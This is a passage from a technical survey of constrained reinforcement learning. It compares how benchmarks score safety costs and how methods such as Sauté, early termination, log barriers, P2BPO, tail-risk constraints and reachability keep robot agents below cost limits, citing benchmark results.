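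They regard this as good behavior. The best route in Circle2D runs beside the forbidden region, and they argue that experience near the boundary helps the agent locate it. This is reasonable in a simulator where the boundary is exact. On a real robot with imperfect position estimates, the same route could be dangerous, and a reader couldn't tell that from a cost of 0.50.

### Scoring rules that erase the difference

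Some tables replace raw average costs with scores that contain less information. In their 2019 comparison, Ray and colleagues used normalized violation, which divides an agent's excess over the cost limit by PPO's excess. Every cost from 0 to the limit of 25 scores zero, so the score can't show whether compliant agents settle at the limit or far below it. It does have one advantage over averaging raw costs across tasks, which is that a cost of 5 on one task can't offset a cost of 45 on another.

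Dividing by PPO's excess also gives equal violations different weights. PPO's costs in Safety-Gymnasium are about 48 on PointGoal1 and 399 on CarButton1, so exceeding the limit by 10 would score 0.43 on the first task and 0.03 on the second. If PPO stayed within the limit, as it does on the easiest CRAX version of Humanoid Height, the formula would divide by one millionth, and exceeding the limit by a single step would score a million.

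A strict pass mark also means that policies with nearly identical costs can get opposite safety ratings. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25. On the easiest Point Goal level, PPOLag passed at 24.9, while FOCOPS failed at 25.1 and P3O at 25.2. PPOLag therefore counted as the better safe method, although it earned a reward of 34.3 and FOCOPS earned 37.2. The uncertainty in these costs is roughly 5 percent, or more than one unsafe step, so they are indistinguishable.

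Across the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO failed the pass mark 27 times between them, 20 of those times with a cost no more than two units above 25. At the middle difficulty, PPOLag passed all eight tasks and PPOPID passed only four, but PPOPID's costs on the other four were between 25.2 and 26.5. The paper also reports the raw costs, so readers can check how narrow each failure was.

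### The case for averages

The standard problem limits expected cost, and the average cost over test episodes estimates it directly. Ranking algorithms by their worst episodes would judge them on something they were not designed to control. For some harms, the designer also cares about the average. If every unsafe step wears a tire by the same amount, the owner of a large fleet can predict the repair bill from the average without knowing how the steps cluster.

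Estimating average cost also takes fewer episodes than estimating how often rare disasters happen. If one episode in 1,000 goes badly wrong, a test of 50 episodes will include no such failure 95 percent of the time. Even the 1,280 episodes behind each of CRAX's main results would include none 28 percent of the time. Because nearly every paper reports average cost, researchers can also compare new results with old ones.

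These are good reasons to keep the average when comparing how well algorithms solve the constrained problem. They are weak reasons to call an agent safe on the strength of it. Most of the missing information is already in the simulator's logs, and a fuller report would include:

- the raw average cost, with the number of seeds and test episodes behind it
- each seed's own average, to separate differences between agents from differences between episodes
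- the share of episodes above the limit, the average of the worst tenth and the single worst episode, with no outliers removed
- the cost rate and cumulative violation during training
- the longest run of unsafe steps, together with episode lengths
- how often the robot comes within a few set distances of a hazard edge, or within a few set speeds of a speed limit, with the same figures for plain PPO

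## Methods that keep agents inside the limit, and what they give up

The standard problem gives agents no reason to keep cost below the limit rather than at it, so a designer who wants lower or more predictable costs has to change the problem. The simplest change is to train with a lower limit. Other methods ration cost within each episode, penalize cost before it reaches the limit, or replace the limit on average cost with a different constraint. Most of these methods give up some reward, and several miss their own targets in published tests.

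### Rationing cost within an episode

*Saute RL* (Sootla et al., 2022) introduced Sauté, which adds the remaining share of the budget to the agent's observations so that the agent can become more careful as the budget runs low. The share starts at 1 and falls with every unsafe step. Once it drops below zero, the agent receives a fixed penalty at each step instead of its usual reward. Sauté aims to keep the agent within the budget in every episode ("almost surely"), not just on average.

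Under Sauté, the shortcut robot could never take its shortcut, because a single use incurs a cost of 100 and the budget is 25. Its reward would be 10 instead of 12.5, and its cost would be zero. If it had many shortcuts of five unsafe steps each, it could take five per episode and use the whole budget every time. Sauté therefore rules out high-cost episodes but gives the agent no reason to leave any budget unused.

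*Saute RL* acknowledges that a guarantee for every episode can be too restrictive. It may also be impossible, for example if a moving object can hit a stationary robot. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes later work on learning the smallest budget that a policy can guarantee.

Sauté has the advantage that a single policy can work with many budgets. Sootla and colleagues start training episodes with randomly chosen budgets, and the designer picks one when testing the agent. Sauté doesn't prevent violations during training, so the same group developed Simmer, described in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022). Simmer adjusts the starting budget as training proceeds, using either a feedback controller or a second learning algorithm.

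Early termination ends the episode once the agent has used up its budget, so the agent loses all the reward it could have earned in the remaining steps. The agent also sees fewer states when episodes often end early. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) adds context models to reduce this problem.

OmniSafe tested a PPO-based and a TRPO-based version of each method, using the same tasks and limit as for the ten algorithms compared earlier. The figures below are again unweighted averages, with PPOLag for comparison.

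| Algorithm | Navigation cost | Tasks above 25 (of 8) | Navigation reward | Velocity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 32.6 | 5 | 4.6 | 12.8 |
| PPOSauté | 26.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 15.0 |
| TRPOSauté | 26.4 | 3 | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| PPOSimmerPID | 25.8 | 4 | 1.6 | 13.1 |
| TRPOSimmerPID | 17.7 | 2 | 3.0 | 13.2 |
| PPOEarlyTerminated | 23.8 | 0 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| TRPOEarlyTerminated | 23.6 | 0 | 10.2 | 6.3 |

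Sauté and Simmer averaged above the limit of 25 in 11 of their 32 navigation results. Some episodes must have exceeded the limit on those tasks, so the agents missed the stricter goal of keeping every episode within it. They also gave up most of the reward. All 16 of their results on the Button tasks were negative, whereas plain PPO earned between 17.5 and 27.0.

Sauté did much better on the velocity tasks. On five of the six, PPOSauté's cost was between 16.2 and 18.9, with deviations of at most 2.4, while PPOLag's deviations ranged from 4.8 to 19.3. PPOSauté earned 1 to 9 percent less reward than PPOLag on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a small loss for such consistent costs, but 45 percent less on Swimmer.

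### What a cost of exactly 25.00 means

Each early-termination method accounts for five of the ten navigation costs of 25.00 ± 0.00 mentioned earlier. PPOEarlyTerminated had this cost on PointGoal2, CarGoal2, PointButton2 and both CarButton tasks. If the stopping rule caps each episode's cost at 25, the average can be 25 only when every episode reaches the cap. The agents therefore probably reached it in every test episode, and the rule ended each one early.

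These agents had still learned something about avoiding hazards. On CarButton1, plain PPO earned a reward of 17.5 at a cost of 374. At that rate, it would have earned about 1.2 by the time its cost reached 25, whereas PPOEarlyTerminated earned 4.5. On the other four tasks where PPOEarlyTerminated's cost was exactly 25.00, it earned between 1.5 and 2.9 times as much as PPO would have at the same cost. With early termination, the agents earned more reward per unsafe step, but they didn't learn to complete an episode safely.

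Ending unsafe episodes early worked much better on most velocity tasks. Both methods had a cost below 1 on Ant, Hopper and Humanoid. On Humanoid, PPOEarlyTerminated took no unsafe steps and earned a reward of 6,321, about 5 percent less than PPOLag. An agent that can avoid speeding altogether would lose much more reward from an early ending than it would gain from a few fast steps.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a related idea that constrains the agent's survival rather than its total cost. The two constraints don't always match. On CarButton, a version with a fixed penalty weight either exceeded the usual cost limit or lost most of its reward.

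### Sauté in CRAX

Sauté often had little effect in the CRAX benchmark. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPOSauté kept cost below the limit of 25 in only 6 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. Plain PPO also did so in three of those six. The other three were the difficulty levels of Reacher Reach. On the easiest level, PPOSauté earned a much higher reward than PPOLag (176.6 versus 100.2) at a much lower cost (6.2 versus 23.9).

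On Point Goal, Sauté's costs were 94.0, 126.9 and 191.0 at the three difficulty levels. PPO's were 100.4, 97.3 and 192.7.

The likely cause is the budget discount, which gives later costs less weight in the total. If a step costs at most 1, a discount of 0.95 keeps the total below 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so it can never reach a budget of 25. With CRAX's standard discount of 0.99, a robot would have to be unsafe in about a quarter of its steps to use up the budget, but PPO's cost on the easiest Point Goal level was only about 100 in 1,000 steps. This explanation assumes that the code compares the discounted total with an unadjusted 25, but it fits the results on that level, where the cost was 99.8 with a discount of 0.95 and 93.6 with 0.99.

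None of the five settings that Tomilin and colleagues tried on Point Goal produced an agent that was both safe and useful. The stricter settings lowered the cost but made the reward negative. With a discount of 0.999, the cost fell to 0.2 and the reward to −0.6. Raising the penalty for exceeding the budget from 1 to 20 reduced the cost to 12.2, but the reward fell from 34.6 to −11.2.

### Barriers that leave a margin

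A log barrier makes cost more expensive as it approaches the limit. Instead of maximizing reward alone, the algorithm maximizes

J_R(π) + η log(d − J_C(π))

where η sets the strength of the barrier. The logarithm falls toward minus infinity as the average cost J_C approaches the limit d. Its slope is equivalent to a price per unsafe step of

η / (d − J_C)

With η = 1 and a limit of 25, the penalty per additional unit of cost is 0.05 at a cost of 5, 0.1 at a cost of 15 and 1 at a cost of 24. The shortcut robot gains 0.1 in reward per unsafe step, so it stops at a cost of 15, where the penalty equals that gain. Its reward is 11.5, which is 1 less than at the limit. With η = 0.1, it would stop at a cost of 24 and get a reward of 12.4.

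This margin is part of the objective and would remain even with perfect measurements, unlike the margins that noise creates in P3O. When the limit binds and reward rises steadily with cost, the margin is η/λ*, where λ* is the value of one more unsafe step. The margin therefore shrinks as unsafe steps become more rewarding, so the agent stays closest to the limit on the tasks where it has most to gain from crossing it. To set a margin of a particular size, a designer would need to know λ*, which varies widely between tasks.

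The barrier also needs a policy that already complies, which an untrained robot's may not, because the logarithm is undefined when the cost is at or above the limit. Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2024) call this assumption unrealistic in *P2BPO*, where they compare several methods with interior-point policy optimization (IPO), which uses a log barrier. IPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 on seven of their eight tasks, with costs of 37 on PointGoal1, 77 on PointButton1 and 143 on CarButton1. In theory IPO should finish below the limit, so these results show how much it depends on the starting policy and on accurate cost estimates.

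As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, had more success with CERL. The agent learns several models of how its surroundings behave and estimates the cost of a policy under each. The barrier applies to the highest of these estimates, so disagreement between the models raises the estimated cost and makes the agent more cautious. The optimizer also takes shorter steps near the limit to keep every new policy within it.

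As and colleagues tested CERL on the three Safety Gym tasks with the Point robot, using camera images, a limit of 25 and more obstacles than usual. They trained five agents per task for 5 million steps. CERL was the only method that stayed within the limit throughout training. LAMBDA, an earlier method that also uses learned models, and CPO took about 1.5 million steps to get within it.

CERL gave up little final reward. LAMBDA slightly outperformed it on the Goal task, and both outperformed CPO on all three tasks. As and colleagues attribute much of CERL's safety to the barrier optimizer, since LAMBDA approaches the same worst-case problem with an augmented Lagrangian. But CERL also estimates uncertainty differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the barrier's effect. CERL's formal guarantee requires a safe starting policy and smooth dynamics, assumptions that As and colleagues say are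 hard to verify in practice.

### A penalty that starts early but ends at the limit

Dey and colleagues wanted some of the barrier's early warning without an infinite penalty. P3O's penalty is zero below the limit and then rises in a straight line. Their method, P2BPO, rounds off the corner with the softplus function:

softplus(x, β) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx))

Here x is the predicted amount by which cost exceeds the limit, so it is negative for a compliant policy. The penalty is almost flat well below the limit. Its slope is half its maximum at the limit and approaches the maximum beyond it. A smaller β spreads this change over a wider range of x, so the penalty starts to affect the agent further below the limit.

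With a fixed penalty weight, this would leave a margin below the limit. Suppose the shortcut robot's full penalty is 1 per unsafe step and β is 0.5. At a cost of about 20.6, the penalty's slope equals the 0.1 the robot gains per unsafe step, so the robot would stop there.

But P2BPO updates the weight, χ, after each batch by the same rule that PPO-Lagrangian uses for its multiplier, so the limit becomes a setpoint again. For the shortcut robot, χ would settle at 0.2, because the penalty per unit of cost at the limit is half of χ and has to be 0.1. The softplus curve may make the approach to the limit smoother, but it can't preserve the margin below it.

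The results fit this analysis. Dey and colleagues trained each method for 15 million steps with three seeds and tested each policy for 128 episodes. P2BPO's costs were 27 on PointGoal1, 22 on CarGoal1 and 24 on both PointButton1 and CarButton1. On a circle task with a simulated car, P2BPO's cost tracked the limit when it was set to 25, 50 and 100, and its reward rose with the limit.

P2BPO gave up a good deal of reward on some tasks. On PointGoal1 it earned a reward of 12 and slightly exceeded the cost limit, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 15 with a cost of 20. On CarButton1 it stayed within the limit but earned −0.2. On a Humanoid running task, β = 1 made the agent cautious and reduced its reward, while β = 100 let its cost fluctuate close to the limit. Dey and colleagues preferred β = 10.

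### Constraining the worst episodes

Another approach constrains conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst episodes (a chosen share of the total), instead of the average over all episodes. As that share shrinks, the constraint gets closer to Sauté's requirement that every episode stay within the limit.

The shortcut robot shows how much this can cost. Each row below applies a limit of 25 to a different group of episodes.

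| Episodes that must average 25 or less | Highest shortcut probability | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 0.25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Worst half | 0.125 | 12.5 | 11.25 |
| Worst tenth | 0.025 | 2.5 | 10.25 |
| Every single episode | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The loss is large because each of the robot's episodes has a cost of either 0 or 100. An agent with more even costs would lose much less. If its episode costs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the worst tenth would average about 8.8 above the mean, so its overall average could be as high as 16. A tail constraint therefore gives an agent a reason to make its costs more predictable. The agent still has a reason to use all the risk it is allowed, so it still settles at the limit, but the limit now applies to its worst episodes.

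Training with a tail constraint doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet it. WCSAC, which trains with such a constraint, still had high tail costs in Eckel and colleagues' PointGoal1 test.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires use a related constraint in UCP, their agent that takes a budget as an input. If C is the cost of an episode and b is the budget, they require

E[max(0, C − b)] ≤ 0

The constraint averages a quantity that can't be negative, so it holds only if no episode's cost exceeds b, except with probability zero. The designer can choose b after training to maximize reward while keeping the average cost at or below 25. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that this gives better control over the tails of the cost distribution.

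When the limit is exactly zero, a Lagrange multiplier can rise after a violation but can never fall after a safe batch, because the measured excess is never negative. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore allow a small tolerance, which lets the multiplier fall when the agent complies.

### Avoiding states with no safe way out

Reachability methods address the braking problem described earlier by treating a robot that is moving too fast to stop in time as unsafe, even while its cost is still zero.

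Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probability that even a very safe policy will eventually enter an unsafe state. Their method, RESPO, trains a neural network p(s) to predict

p(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise γ p(s′)

where s′ is the next state and γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps from an unavoidable violation has a value of about 0.90.

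The policy then maximizes, in simplified form,

(1 − p)(reward − λ × cost) − p × cost

where reward and cost are expected future totals. When safety is still possible, p is near 0 and the agent seeks reward while a multiplier pushes its future cost toward zero. When a violation is unavoidable, p is near 1 and the agent concentrates on minimizing the damage and getting back to safety. The designer doesn't set a limit of 25, so the agent has no budget to use up.

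Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on Safety Gym's CarGoal and PointButton tasks, training five agents per method for 9 million steps and reporting the results as curves. On CarGoal, RESPO earned the most reward of the safe methods and kept its cost within an acceptable range. On PointButton, it earned high reward with one of the lowest costs. RCRL, an earlier reachability method, earned slightly more reward than RESPO on PointButton but had over three times as many violations.

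PPOLag earned less reward than RESPO on both tasks, and Ganai and colleagues remark that on these tasks it "always converges to the cost threshold". On PointButton, RESPO also had fewer violations, so PPOLag could have earned more without exceeding its threshold. But on a HalfCheetah task that forbids running too far backward, PPOLag stayed well below its threshold, and RESPO had no violations.

Ganai and colleagues found that PPOLag with a limit of zero also had few violations but earned almost no reward, because the multiplier quickly became too large. RESPO partly avoids this problem by reducing the multiplier's influence in states where a violation is unavoidable.

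RESPO's main drawback may be the tuning it needs, since the network p(s) has to learn more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier. Making the learning rate of p(s) ten times higher or lower cut the reward by about half, and a hundredfold change removed almost all of it.

Reachability can still let a robot travel close to a hazard's edge. If the robot can reliably follow the edge without crossing it, p(s), the probability of a later violation, stays low, as does the prediction of an accurate cost critic. The method favors earlier braking and more room for random errors, but it adds no extra distance for dangers the simulator leaves out.

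### Training with a lower limit

A designer can also create a margin by training with a limit of 20 when 25 is acceptable. The shortcut robot would then choose p = 0.2 and earn 12 instead of 12.5, a loss of 4 percent. However, a Lagrange multiplier would still bring the cost back up to the new limit whenever it fell below 20.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) includes a test at this limit on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. These are the results for PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true cost:

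| Task | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,803 | 20.8 |
| Walker2d | 3,075 | 19.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,248 | 19.7 |
| Goal | 23.5 | 20.7 |
| Push | 1.8 | 19.8 |
| Button | 2.6 | 18.5 |

All six costs are within 1.5 units of 20, so a designer who could accept 25 would have a margin of at least 4 on every task. The agents still used nearly all of their budget. Along with CRAX's tests at limits of 15, 25 and 35, this is good evidence that the cost at which PPO-Lagrangian settles changes with the limit.

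How much reward an agent gives up to stay inside the limit depends heavily on the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* attributes the very low rewards on Push and Button to using the same strict limit on every task, and recommends setting limits to suit each one. The table doesn't show how much of the loss comes from lowering the limit from 25 to 20. Button rewards were also low in OmniSafe's tests at 25, where PPOLag earned 4.6 on PointButton1 and 0.3 on CarButton1.

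A margin of 5 may also be too small for the number of test episodes. At p = 0.2, the shortcut robot's measured average would still exceed 25 in about 24 percent of 30-episode batches. With 1,280 episodes per batch, the robot could have a true average of about 23 and still pass 95 percent of the time. Running more test episodes is therefore an alternative to giving up more reward.

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (November 2026) builds this reasoning into training. Its algorithm tightens the limit to allow for the finite number of samples, and makes a second correction because the data come from a slightly different policy. The allowance for finite samples produced most of the improvement in compliance. The corrections don't cover errors in the network that predicts cost, and covering them could make the agent even more cautious. Tightening several constraints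 at once may also restrict learning too much, according to the paper.

Some methods tighten the limit gradually, but that alone doesn't create a lasting margin. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a limit above d, so that the agent can explore before its cost predictions become reliable, and lowers it to d in equal steps. If the limit fell from 50 to 25, the agent would then train at 25, just as it would under a fixed limit. To leave a margin, the schedule would have to continue below 25.

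A limit can also be too strict for the agent to meet. In *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which robot hands play the piano, CPO and CUP trained under four limits on the hands' power use, from 4.32 to 144. CPO played less accurately and earned less reward under the two strictest limits. Relaxing the limit didn't consistently help CUP, which played least accurately under the loosest one. After 5 million steps, the average cost of both algorithms was still above 4.32, the strictest limit.
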